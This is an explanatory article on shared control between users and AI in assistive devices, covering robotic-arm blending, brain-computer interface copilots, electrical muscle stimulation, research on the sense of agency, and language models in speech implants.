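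Many systems therefore vary a with the AI's confidence. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a robot for which a rises with confidence but never exceeds 0.8, because earlier studies had found that users prefer to keep control and correct the robot. A user who wants the robot to take over can give no input. Even with this cap, a user who disagrees with the AI when a is 0.8 has to command more than four times the AI's speed to make the arm go the other way.

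The hand's movement also depends on how confidence is measured. If a equaled the probability of the leading goal, it would be 0.57 after the first signal, and the hand would drift towards the water. If a equaled the gap between the two probabilities, it would be only 0.14, and the hand would move towards the tea at about 7 cm per second. Neither rule works well if the probabilities are wrong. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* reports that current systems combining a brain decoder with a language model do not reliably assign higher confidence to correct predictions than to incorrect ones.

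Averaging can also produce a movement that neither the user nor the AI chose. If the user steers left around a glass and the AI steers right, the average may go straight into the glass. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) criticises linear blending for reducing the AI's input to a single best decision before averaging. An AI that considered both routes could follow the user to the left.

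### An arm that takes over near the object

Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, tested blending with two people with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs). Both controlled a robotic arm through electrodes implanted in the brain. A camera system recognised objects from a library, and each object had a 25 cm long, cone-shaped zone around the best approach to it. Outside the zone, the user had full control of where the hand went. When the hand entered the zone, the software inferred that the user wanted that object and began to help.

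The AI's share of control grew as the hand approached the grasping position. Under Downey and colleagues' formula, the user and the AI had equal shares about 15 cm away. At half that distance the user's share was about 3%, and at the grasping position it was 0.1%. Users regained full control if they steered the hand out of the zone, but this must have been difficult in the last few centimetres, where their commands had little effect. They could still prevent a grasp, because the hand closed on the object only when they commanded it to.

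Both participants moved cubes more successfully with the help than without it, and rated the task as less difficult. The conditions came in random order and the participants were not told which one they were in, which makes their ratings more convincing than in an open comparison, although they may have noticed the help. One participant also had to lift a particular cube when another stood 10 cm away. The software had no information about which cube was the target, yet he succeeded in 92% of trials, so blending still let him choose between the cubes.

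### The UCLA copilot

Implants like these require brain surgery. In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025, Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) studied how far an AI could make up for the weaker signals that electrodes on the scalp record. According to UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), three of the four participants had no motor impairment and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down.

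Each participant wore a cap that recorded electroencephalography (EEG), the brain's electrical activity measured from outside the skull. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, explains that a neural network extracted features from the EEG, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, turned them into an intended movement. This decoder kept adjusting to its user during use. An AI "copilot" then estimated the user's goal and helped complete the movement. Sangjoon Lee, a member of the team, told the University of Illinois, in *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*, that the copilot used context such as video of the robotic arm, along with the task's dynamics, the control history and the decoder's current output.

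In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. The review reports that the copilot raised the rate of target hits 2.1-fold for the participants without paralysis and 3.9-fold for the paralysed participant. The study's preprint, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, reported a gain of up to 4.3-fold.

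In the other task, participants used a robotic arm to move four blocks to designated places on a table. The paralysed participant could not do this without the copilot. With it, he took about six and a half minutes, and the review gives his success rate as 93%.

These effects are large, but the evidence for patients comes from one man. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer at the Miguel Hernández University of Elche who was not involved in the study, calls it a preliminary proof of concept in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). He notes that it had no control group and that its tasks did not simulate everyday activities. The participant's paralysis affected his legs, whereas a robotic arm would most help people who cannot use their own arms.

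Fernández adds that the copilot reduces mental effort "without taking control away from the user". That may be right, but UCLA and the review report only speeds and success rates, which cannot establish it. A cursor can reach the right target quickly even if its user doesn't feel in control of it. Researchers would need to ask participants how much each movement felt like their own, ideally without telling them whether the copilot was on. Whether people can judge this accurately is a separate question about the sense of agency.

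### When the wanted goal is not on the list

The cursor task had eight targets, but a user at home may want something that is not on the software's list of goals. Bayes' rule handles this badly because a missing goal has a starting probability of zero, and the rule updates by multiplication, so no signal can raise it.

Suppose the user of the robotic arm wants milk, which stands just beyond the tea, but the software can choose only water or tea as the target. Signals aimed at the milk fit tea better than water, so each one makes the software more confident that the user wants tea. If a, the software's share of control, rises with its confidence, the user also loses control of the arm.

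Designers could add "something else" to the list of goals. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.05, water with 0.76 and tea with 0.19, and each of two independent signals is five times as likely under "something else" as under either drink. The probability of "something else" rises to 21% after the first signal and 57% after the second, making it the most likely goal. The software could then set a to zero and leave the steering to the user. This works only if the signals for an unlisted goal differ from those for a listed one, and the signals for the milk behind the tea may look like those for the tea.

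The review lists environments with unknown targets as a direction for future work. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) also note in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* that methods that learn to infer intent from data often struggle with intentions outside their training data. The arm that Downey and colleagues tested would do somewhat better with an unfamiliar object, because the object has no zone around it and so the user keeps full control unless a familiar object is nearby.

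A system can also blend the user's and the AI's actions without a list of goals. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a method for training robots in which a person steps in when the robot goes wrong. The robot executes a blend of the person's action and its own, and engineers use the blended action to train it further. The robot does not need to identify the goal, but it also cannot use knowledge of the goal to compensate for a poor signal, which was the reason for adding a copilot.

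A wrong goal does most harm when the user chooses once and the AI does everything else. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *NI-ACT*, using recordings of brain activity from monkeys and a simulated robotic arm. Their software read a goal from a short stretch of activity and kept it fixed while the robot used a camera to find and grasp one of three cubes. The best version grasped the intended cube in 81% of 132 new scenes. When Li and colleagues swapped in a recording made for a different goal, the robot's behaviour changed to match, which is good evidence that the brain signal determined the choice. But an error in reading the goal lasts for the whole movement, and no user could object to one in this test because the monkeys were not controlling the robot when the recordings were made.

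### Generative muscle stimulation

In all these examples the AI moves a cursor or a robot, but the system in *Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2025) moves the user's own limbs with electrical muscle stimulation (EMS). Earlier EMS systems could produce only movements that someone had programmed for a particular object, such as shaking a can of spray paint. This system generates its instructions when the user asks for help.

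One of their examples is a traveller in Germany who cannot open a window that tilts inwards from the top. She says "EMS, help me open this window for ventilation", and the system proceeds in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that handles text and images, receives her request, her location and a picture from her camera glasses. It writes a short tutorial for opening the window. Separate software identifies which hand is holding an object, since the model might otherwise assume the right hand.
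2. The model turns the tutorial into a sequence of movements that takes account of her current pose, which a sensor suit and the glasses track.
3. For each movement, the model selects stimulations from a list of those that the system can produce.
4. A set of fixed rules, with no AI model involved, checks every stimulation against the limits of the joints and her pose. It blocks impossible movements. If a joint can make only part of a movement, the rules pass the remainder to the next joint towards the torso, so that a 45-degree turn of the wrist might become 14 degrees at the wrist and 31 at the elbow.

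The system announces which parts of the body it will move and waits for the user to confirm. After the stimulation, it takes another picture to check the result, and it can repeat a step up to five times.

The fixed rules protect the joints, but they don't check whether a movement serves the user's purpose. If the model misidentified cooking oil as spray paint, it could make her shake the can, and the rules would allow it because shaking a can is safe for the arm.

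Ho and colleagues tested what each part of the system contributed by removing one part at a time, a method called an ablation study. They wrote ideal instructions for 12 tasks and scored how far the generated ones departed from them, with a heavier penalty for serious errors. The full system scored 15.4, where lower is better. Without information about pose it scored 24.6, without context 28.4, and without knowledge of joint limits and the user's preferences 30.8. GPT-4.1, given little more than a list of valid movements, scored 45.6. The differences between the versions depend heavily on the penalties, which the researchers chose. When every error counts equally, the full system scores 10, the three reduced versions score 11, 12 and 13, and GPT-4.1 scores 19. The results are strong evidence for combining the parts but weaker evidence for any single one.

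The user study tested whether people notice when the instructions are wrong. Twelve people attempted six tasks each. They received correct instructions for opening the window, and all of them opened it. For the other five tasks, the researchers planted an error in the first set of instructions, such as stimulating the wrong hand or turning the neck instead of the wrist. Participants could ask the system to think again, which produced correct instructions.

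Participants succeeded in 54 of the 60 trials with planted errors (90%). The reported percentages imply that they asked for new instructions in 39 of these trials and succeeded without asking in the other 15. Some participants ignored the faulty step. One saw that the system was moving his left hand and made the movement with his right. Others found meaning in movements that had none. One took a pointless bend of the elbow as advice to look through a camera's viewfinder.

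Five of the six failures involved the can of spray paint. Ho and colleagues counted these as failures because the participants painted successfully but never understood that they should have shaken the can first. People noticed errors more readily when the task was visibly unfinished, such as when the nails stayed on the table or the bottle stayed shut, than when it looked finished.

The study did not test the complete system in real time. An experimenter listened for commands and triggered instructions that the system had generated in advance, partly because generating them takes about 24 seconds on average. Participants also did not hear the spoken preview.

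In the complete system, users can stop the stimulation by saying "EMS stop" or by moving against it. The interaction ends if sensors detect a joint moving opposite to the instruction, and the stimulation halts if a joint fails to move for three seconds. The voice commands run as a separate process, so they work while the rest of the system is busy. Moving against the stimulation is probably the more natural reaction to an unwanted movement, but some of the people who most need physical help are not strong enough to overcome the current.

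With electrical muscle stimulation (EMS), unlike with a robotic arm, no formula has to blend the user's and the AI's commands, because the user's nerves and the electrodes act on the same muscles and the limb combines their effects. The nearest equivalent to the formula's *a* is the strength of the current, which users can set by voice. "Actuate" moves the limb at the strongest level the user has accepted, "nudge" uses a weaker current, and "tactile" produces a sensation without a contraction, so that the user feels which muscles to use and makes the whole movement alone.

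### When more automation helps, and when users want less

More help from the AI seems to benefit people with the weakest signals most. In the UCLA study, the paralysed participant's rate of target hits rose by a larger factor than that of the others, and this participant could move the blocks only with the copilot. For someone who cannot otherwise do a task, losing some control over the details may matter little. The study had only one paralysed participant, so it cannot establish how general this pattern is.

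Automating the parts of a movement that the user cares least about also helps. Downey and colleagues let the user choose the object and control most of the reach, and had the computer align the hand. They argue that this preserves the user's agency, and they cite reports that users of some shared-control systems become frustrated when the system is obviously acting autonomously. Farhadi and colleagues warn that systems that often override the user without a clear reason can lose the user's trust.

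An alternative to blending is policy shaping, in which the AI takes the user's input into account but sends the only command that the robot receives. It can start to help before it has settled on a goal, for instance by moving the robot forwards when both cups the user might want are ahead. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023), drawing on work by Javdani and colleagues, notes that users performed better with this approach in some situations but felt less comfortable with it, a drawback that completion times alone would not reveal.

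An exoskeleton can automate a movement while leaving its timing to the wearer. *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control* reports a test in which seven able-bodied men drank from a cup with a powered frame on the right arm. The frame carried out each stage, such as reaching, grasping or moving back, only after the wearer started it with a brain signal or an eye movement. Starting a stage took about two seconds on average. The wearer could therefore stop the sequence between stages by doing nothing, which is easier than pulling against a motor. However, all the participants had working arms, and the test did not compare this arrangement with ones that gave the wearer more or less control. Most of the other studies here compared some help with none, so they are better evidence that help is useful than evidence of how much help users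 would choose.

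## Can users tell whether they or the device acted?

Users who signal each stage of an exoskeleton's movement know that they started it. When a user's own nerves and a muscle stimulator act on the same finger within a few hundredths of a second of each other, it is harder to tell which started the movement. Users then have to rely on their sense of agency, the feeling that they acted, which can mislead them. They may feel that they made a movement that an electric current produced, or fail to recognise as their own an act that began in their brain.

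### Where the feeling comes from

The comparator model is the leading explanation of how people sense that they caused an action. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of that command to predict what the movement will look and feel like, and compares the prediction with the actual sensory feedback. If the two match, the person experiences the movement as their own. *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction* (Hila, 2025) describes a further comparison, between the result the person wanted and the result the brain estimates, which is supposed to produce the feeling of being in control. People rarely notice this feeling when all goes well, because only mismatches disturb it.

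The model predicts that a movement should feel foreign if a stimulator's current bends a finger before the brain has sent any command, because the brain has no predicted sensation to compare with the actual one. If the current arrives when the command is already on its way, the sensation comes roughly as predicted, and the movement may feel voluntary.

Evidence from patients suggests the model is incomplete. Hila, drawing on work by Synofzik, notes that some people with damage to the parietal lobe cannot detect a mismatch between their movements and what they see, yet report no loss of agency. People who have lost sensation in their limbs can report disturbed agency even when prediction and feedback agree. Hila concludes that comparing prediction with feedback is necessary but not sufficient for a sense of agency. He also points out that the comparison can't distinguish absorbed, purposeful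 activity from "doom scrolling", in which every swipe does what the user expects but the session as a whole doesn't serve the user's goals.

Other cues must therefore contribute. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people feel they caused an act if they thought of it just beforehand, the result fits the thought and they see no other likely cause. In one of his experiments, an experimenter stood behind each participant and put both arms through the sleeves of the participant's smock. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, especially when they heard instructions announcing each movement. They had sent no commands to those arms, so a comparison based on motor commands can't easily explain the result.

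### Ratings and intentional binding

Researchers usually measure the sense of agency by asking participants to rate it after each movement, from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, class this as a judgement of agency, which people form after the act, as distinct from the feeling they have during it. People can base that judgement on anything they know by then, including whether the movement turned out well. Ratings are also relative, so the same stimulation may score higher in an experiment whose other conditions feel worse.

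The main indirect measure is intentional binding. In 2002 the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and his colleagues reported that when people act voluntarily, they perceive the act and its effect as closer together in time than they are. When the movement is involuntary, the gap seems longer than it is. For example, if a key press causes a tone 400 ms later, someone who pressed the key freely might judge the gap to be 350 ms, while someone whose finger a machine pushed down might judge it to be 430 ms.

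Researchers commonly measure binding in two ways. In the Libet clock method, participants watch a fast-moving clock hand and report where it was at the act and at the effect. This shows which of the two has shifted in their perception, but it takes a long time and interferes with visual tasks. In interval estimation, participants estimate the time between the act and the effect, which is quicker but doesn't show which one shifted.

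Intentional binding, the perceived shortening of the gap between an action and its result, is hard to interpret in research on muscle stimulation. After the current pushes a user's finger onto a screen, the user often presses voluntarily a moment later, so a shortened gap before the tone could reflect either movement. For this reason, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, used ratings of agency. Neither binding nor ratings can identify what caused a movement. Researchers have to establish that separately, using the timing of the current and the user's normal reaction time.

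### Preemptive Action

Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes tested whether a stimulator could speed up people's reactions and still leave them feeling that they had acted. Twelve people tapped a target on a touchscreen with the ring finger as soon as it appeared. Electrodes on the forearm could bend the finger with a single pulse, and vibrating motors masked the tingling. The pulse came at a random moment between 200 ms before the target appeared and 400 ms after it. Each participant made and rated 50 taps.

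When the pulse coincided with the target, taps came far sooner than anyone could react, and the average rating was 1.25. When the pulse came about 300 ms later, the average rating was 6.81, but participants gained no time. Between these extremes, ratings fell as the gain in speed grew. If g is the number of milliseconds by which a tap beats the person's normal reaction time, the curve fitted to all twelve people is:

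agency = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (g − 77.6)))

On this curve, agency runs from 0 at the bottom of the rating scale to 1 at the top. It is 0.79 with no gain, 0.65 with a gain of 40 ms, 0.49 at 80 ms and 0.20 at 160 ms. Kasahara and colleagues chose 80 ms as the best compromise. They assumed a normal reaction time of 280 ms and allowed 40 ms for the pulse to bring the finger to the screen, so the pulse had to come 280 − 80 − 40 = 160 ms after the target. With an 80 ms gain, people still felt they had acted, but their sense of agency was only about halfway up the scale.

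A second experiment tested the pulse at 160 ms on 12 new people. They rated their sense of agency higher with this pulse than with one delivered as soon as the target appeared, but lower than with a sham pulse that tingled without moving the finger, which averaged 6.4. When they relaxed and let the current move the finger, the average was 1.1, so the current gave people a sense of agency only if they were also trying to tap. The gain in speed was probably smaller than the headline figure. These participants had averaged 229 ms in practice, so by the same arithmetic a pulse at 160 ms would have made them about 30 ms faster.

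Participants' comments from the first experiment suggest how the timing worked. One said the stimulation and the voluntary movement seemed "to get integrated". Another rated trials 7 when he believed there had been no stimulation, although in many of them the current had moved his finger first.

Kasahara, Takada and colleagues, in *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time*, repeated the timing experiment with 18 people and a more precise touch sensor. They chose a gain of 40 ms, lower than in the earlier experiment, and attributed the difference to the better sensor. At this gain, 15 of the 18 still scored above the middle of the scale. Seventeen of these people then trained with the stimulator. Immediately afterwards, with the device off, they reacted about 8 ms faster than before if the pulses had been timed for a 40 ms gain, and about 4 ms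 faster if the pulses had coincided with the light. The 4 ms improvement was not distinguishable from no change. The researchers concluded that keeping a sense of agency is key to this kind of learning, but this is premature because the difference between the two kinds of training was not statistically significant.

### When the current and the user disagree

Participants in these experiments had only one possible action, so the current could not cause a wrong one. In *Whose Touch is This?*, Tajima, Nishida and colleagues (2022) gave people two options. They adapted the Stroop test, which usually asks people to name the colour of a word's ink while the word spells a different colour. Participants answered two-choice questions by tapping with the left or right hand, while a stimulator moved one of their hands before or after they would have tapped unaided. The current could match a participant's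 intended answer, correct a mistake or force a wrong answer on someone about to give the right one.

When the participant's choice matched the current's, participants were more willing to claim the touch as their own if the outcome was good. When the choices differed, participants attributed the touch to whichever had been faster, so they lost their sense of agency when the current acted first. The effect of good outcomes is a problem for anyone who relies on ratings, because a correct answer can strengthen a person's claim to a touch without changing what caused it.

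In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) tried to speed people up without moving them. A magnetic coil on the head delivered a pulse over the motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands to muscles. At about 81% of the strength that produces a muscle response, the pulse was too weak to move the hand but should make the neurons easier to activate. Twelve people tapped a key 20 times with this priming, 20 times with an equally strong pulse to a region unrelated to movement (the sham condition), and 20 times with muscle stimulation timed to give a similar gain in speed.

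Participants reported much more agency with priming than with muscle stimulation. Their ratings for priming and sham did not differ significantly, but 12 people are too few to show the two are equivalent. The evidence for faster reactions is weak. The main test found no significant difference in reaction time between the conditions (p = 0.097). The reported gain of about 8 ms comes from a supplementary analysis that accounts for variation between trials.

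The study also illustrates that ratings depend on the other conditions in an experiment. Its muscle stimulation scored lower than that in *Preemptive Action*, even with favourable timing. The researchers attribute this to the fact that participants in 2019 could compare the well-timed pulse with obviously forced movements, whereas those in 2025 compared it with conditions in which nothing forced them to move.

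### Myo-Action and the muscle's own signal

Electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to detect the electrical activity that begins in muscles shortly before a limb moves. In *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use EMG to trigger a stimulator. Their device sends current to a finger muscle only after detecting activity in that muscle. The current starts about 0.3 ms after detection and lasts 40 ms.

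This still saves time because an electrically induced contraction builds up faster than a voluntary one. The nervous system normally activates small, slow muscle fibres before large, fast ones, which allows fine control of force. Electrical current activates both kinds together. Tanaka and colleagues cite a study in which the delay before a contraction took effect was about 23 ms when voluntary and 10 ms when induced.

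Twelve people tested the device. When they only had to press a sensor as soon as a green light came on, they took 175 ms on average with the device and 199 ms without it. They then did a go/no-go task, in which they had to press for a green light but not for a red one. This task compared the device with a stimulator that always fired about 179 ms after the light, following the method of *Preemptive Action*.

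| Go/no-go task | Myo-Action | Fixed timing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency rating, green light | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Agency rating, red light | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Correct responses | 89.2% | 50.4% |
| Reaction time, green light | 242 ms | 232 ms |

Half the lights were red, so a stimulator that pressed every time would be right about half the time, and participants rarely managed to resist it. Three of them said they had stopped engaging with the task because the finger was going to move anyway. Myo-Action sometimes fired when it shouldn't have, which accounts for errors in its column. When participants had a decision to make, they responded about 16 ms faster with Myo-Action and about 26 ms faster with the fixed-timing stimulator than their 258 ms average in unaided practice.

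The large difference in ratings for red lights is partly due to how the comparison was designed. When Myo-Action worked properly on those trials, it did not move the finger, so people naturally felt in control. The green-light ratings are a fairer test, and Myo-Action did better there too. Participants did not rate unaided presses in this task, so the study does not show how much the device reduces users' sense of agency compared with using no device.

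### Why waiting differs from guessing

On a green light, the two stimulators send current to the same muscle at nearly the same time. They differ mainly when the user decides not to press. The fixed-timing stimulator still fires, because its design assumes that the user will press whenever there is a light. Myo-Action normally stays off, because a user who decides not to press doesn't activate the muscle.

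Better prediction would remove only some of the errors. A stimulator with a camera could learn to ignore red lights. But if a photographer decides at the last moment not to take a picture, perhaps out of consideration for the person in it, the scene may look exactly as it would have if she had taken it, though her muscle will still reflect her decision.

A device that waits for muscle activity can save only part of the few hundredths of a second between that activity and movement, whereas a predictive device can move users before they have noticed anything. Waiting also requires a usable muscle signal, which many paralysed people lack. Brain signals are an alternative, but Tanaka and colleagues report that an earlier brain-triggered system had error rates of up to about 30%. A muscle signal also does not show why the muscle is active, so a startled twitch might set off the stimulator just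 as a decision would. Myo-Action's users can turn detection off with a touch button, and its developers have so far limited it to simple movements.

### Feeling in control without being in control

Well-timed stimulation can make people feel in control of something that a machine determined. In *Preemptive Action*, the current also moved relaxed fingers, so it would have brought the finger down at the same moment even if the participant had decided not to tap. A user's report of "I did that" is therefore weak evidence about who was in control, and a company could not show that its device respects users' choices by reporting high agency ratings alone.

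So far, experiments have shown that people can feel they made a movement the device triggered only when the device changed the timing of a movement they already meant to make. They have not shown that a stimulator can make people accept a choice they would have rejected, and the go/no-go results suggest that people notice when it forces one on them. It is still unclear what happens when a user hasn't decided. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes deliberately left choice out of their experiments because people tend to rationalise their choices afterwards, and they think a stimulator could force choices that users would later justify. Some users of generative muscle stimulation similarly found reasons for pointless movements.

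Nancy Smith, the implant user whose on-screen piano seemed to play itself, had the opposite experience. Scientific American explains that, besides the implant in her motor cortex, she had one in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning. The software could therefore act before she consciously tried to play. According to the comparator model, the sound came before she had sent the command her brain would have used to predict it. It also came before the conscious thought that Wegner's account requires.

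There are other possible explanations, since Smith felt no keys under her fingers and knew that a computer was decoding her brain activity. Her account is also one person's recollection, without ratings or binding measurements. But if the early signal did cause the notes, the system took away more than a feeling. People can abandon a plan before they carry it out, and software that acts on the plan removes that opportunity. How accurately the software reads the signal matters less here than whether the signal is an intention or only preparation that might not have led to action.

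Matt Angle, chief executive of Paradromics, told Scientific American that AI gives users an "interesting dial" between agency and speed. He asked whether users who give up some control will experience the resulting actions as disembodied or come to feel that they had wanted them all along. Smith's description fits the first possibility, while comments from participants in *Preemptive Action* come closer to the second.

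### Telling a computer to act

Many wearable assistants carry out instructions rather than act on the user's body. Didion and colleagues studied this case in two online experiments, published as a preprint in October 2026. In the first, 36 people pressed a key, which caused a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square moved that way. People showed binding between their key press and the beep, but they overestimated the time between the voice and the movement. The researchers interpret this overestimate as an absence of agency over the final result.

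The second experiment, with 50 people, removed the beep and turned the task into a game. In one condition, participants chose left or right with an arrow key, the voice repeated the choice, and a ghost moved that way to win or lose points. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked the direction at random. Participants underestimated the gap between key press and voice by about 42 ms, after a statistical adjustment for the gap's true length. They overestimated the gap between voice and movement by about 31 ms, which was not significantly different from zero. Neither result differed between the two conditions. But when asked whether they had caused the ghost to move, those who had chosen the direction mostly said yes, and those who had pressed the space bar mostly said no, even when they had won points.

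The difference between people's judgements in the two conditions is the stronger finding. The timing results are harder to interpret because the second gap ran from the computer's voice to the ghost's movement and included nothing the participant did. The absence of binding there doesn't establish that people felt no link between their own key press and the movement. The adjustment also sets the average error across all the estimates to about zero, so if one gap comes out too short, the other will tend to come out too long. Didion and colleagues also acknowledge that moving a ghost in a game is very different from sending a message or spending money.

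### Who is responsible for an assisted act?

Suppose a cyclist wears a stimulator that speeds up her reactions. Her hand closes on the brake, and the rider behind crashes into her. She may believe that she braked, or that the device did, and the experiments suggest that she could be wrong either way.

One view is that she is responsible, because she chose the device, switched it on and wanted to brake quickly. This view benefits people who depend on such technology. If a decoder's help were enough to make an act someone else's, nothing that a person wrote or played on a computer they can use only through an implant would count as their own act. Didion and colleagues also want users to take responsibility for what computers do on their instructions. Because users may not feel responsible, the team recommends designs that make people stop and reflect, including deliberate "friction" such as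 an extra step before an action.

Friction, such as a confirmation screen, suits an assistant that is about to send a message, but it can't help the cyclist, whose device acts within a fifth of a second. Companies may also use confirmation screens to shift blame onto users who had little real choice. Participants in the go/no-go task knew not to press on red, but with the fixed-timing stimulator they usually couldn't stop themselves, so blaming them for the result would be unfair.

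Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, puts more of the burden on developers. Scientific American reports that she and her colleagues have proposed giving companies that make brain-computer interfaces a legal fiduciary duty to act in their users' best interests, as doctors must for their patients. If the same duty applied to the cyclist's device, its maker would have to justify letting it brake based on a prediction. But because the duty is owed to the user, it would not settle what the cyclist or the company owes to the rider who hit her.

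It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party could control. If the device waits for the cyclist's muscle signal and she decided to brake, the act is largely hers, even if the current made it faster. If the device acts on a prediction and would have closed her hand whatever she decided, the maker bears more responsibility, unless she knew how often it was wrong and used it in traffic anyway. A time-stamped record of the muscle signal and the current could help show which happened, and would be better evidence than her memory of how the braking felt.

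## Whose words come out of a speech implant?

When an implant turns brain activity into speech, a language model helps choose the words. A language model is software that estimates which sequences of words are more likely than others. Users can therefore face a version of the cyclist's problem, in which a sentence they did not entirely choose comes out in their own voice.

Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old climate campaigner, has ALS and can no longer speak intelligibly. He now talks to his family and colleagues through an implant (*Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis*, 2026). He used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, 2026).

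### From attempted speech to a voice

One sentence the system got right was "can you turn on the air conditioning i am getting hot". As Harrell tries to say it, 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech pick up the firing of nearby neurons. Every 80 ms, a neural network converts recent activity into probabilities for silence and for each of the 39 phonemes, or speech sounds, of American English. At the start of "can", the sound "k" should get a high probability, but "g" may come close because the mouth forms the two in almost the same way.

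A language model combines these probabilities with the statistics of English to find the most likely words in a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on a screen as Harrell speaks. When he finishes, the software decodes the whole utterance again and a large language model re-scores the candidate sentences. With the newest decoder, this step typically takes 1.8 seconds. Harrell can then correct the text with his eyes or a cursor, rate its accuracy, and have it read aloud in a synthetic voice that imitates the one he had before ALS.

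### "Bills" and "pills"

A decoder of this kind scores each candidate sentence on how well it fits the brain signal and on how common it is:

log score = log P(signal | sentence) + w × log P(sentence)

This is Bayes' rule, which the robotic arm used to choose between water and tea, with an adjustable weight *w* on the language model.

Suppose a user tries to say "I need my bills", and the language model rates "I need my pills" as ten times more likely. The lips form "b" and "p" almost identically, so the decoder can easily confuse them. If the language model's weight *w* is 1 and a clear signal fits "bills" 30 times better than "pills", the decoder favours "bills" by three to one. If the user is tired and the signal fits "bills" only three times better, the decoder favours "pills" by ten to three. A carer then brings medication, and nothing in the sentence suggests a mistake. With the same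 weak signal, lowering *w* to 0.5 would shrink the language model's tenfold advantage for "pills" to about 3.2, leaving the two sentences almost tied.

*Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) varied the weight given to the language model, using data from magnetic sensors outside the head. Thirteen trained musicians listened to two poems or imagined them. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate weight in both cases, but the best weight was higher for imagined speech, which fits the idea that a language model is more useful when the brain signal is weaker. The paper suggests that future speech implants could rely more on context when the signal is uncertain. That should reduce total errors, but the implant would be most likely to replace a user's unusual words with predictable ones when the user is tired and the signal is weaker.

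### Speed and error rates, 2023 to 2026

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the word error rate. They ask the user to say a sentence shown on a screen, count the wrong, missing and extra words in the output, and divide by the number of words in the original.

Two studies published in August 2023 set the earlier standard. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS from electrodes inside her brain. The other study, by Sean Metzger and colleagues, also animated a face on a screen. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* gives its speed and error rate, and *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) gives its vocabulary.

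| Study | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, speaking with sound | 125,000 | 31 | under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, mouthing silently | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

Accuracy has improved greatly since 2023, but speed has not. Other researchers have tried to shorten the delay before the voice starts. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a streaming system, published in 2025, that produced its first sound about 1.1 seconds after detecting an attempt to speak. The system reached 47.5 words per minute with a 1,024-word vocabulary, compared with about 160 words per minute in natural conversation.

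Harrell's results at home were less impressive than those in the table. He used the system for 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. The first output was completely correct for 53.3% of them, he corrected another 12.9%, and he rated 26.1% as mostly correct. That leaves about 8% incorrect. Part of the gap arises because one wrong word keeps a sentence from counting as completely correct. His sentences averaged just under 11 words, so if each word had an independent 96.5% chance of being right, about 68% of sentences would be perfect. The rest of the gap suggests that free conversation is harder to decode than prompted sentences, although he also used an older decoder for most of the period.

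The companies have published less. Paradromics says that its first long-term participant has moved from prompted sentences to choosing her own words, and that two of her free sentences came out exactly as she intended. Two sentences are too few to estimate an error rate. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) reports that Neuralink has shown a man with ALS, Kenneth Shock, speaking through its implant in a synthetic copy of his own voice. Neuralink gave no precise accuracy figures, according to РБК-Україна's *Управління iPhone силою думки*, which covers a demonstration of phone calls through the implant.

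### The language model's share

The clearest evidence comes from Willett and colleagues, who reprocessed their recordings with a better language model. The word error rate fell from 23.8% to 17.4%, a drop of more than a quarter, even though they used the same brain data and the same phoneme decoder, which got 19.7% of phonemes wrong.

The phoneme sequences often made sense without a language model, but Willett and colleagues seem too generous in concluding from this that good performance is "not overly reliant" on one. If one phoneme in five is wrong and the errors are independent, only about a third of five-phoneme words are decoded correctly. Restricting the vocabulary helped even more than improving the model. With 50 allowed words, the word error rate was 9.1%, even though 21.4% of phonemes were wrong.

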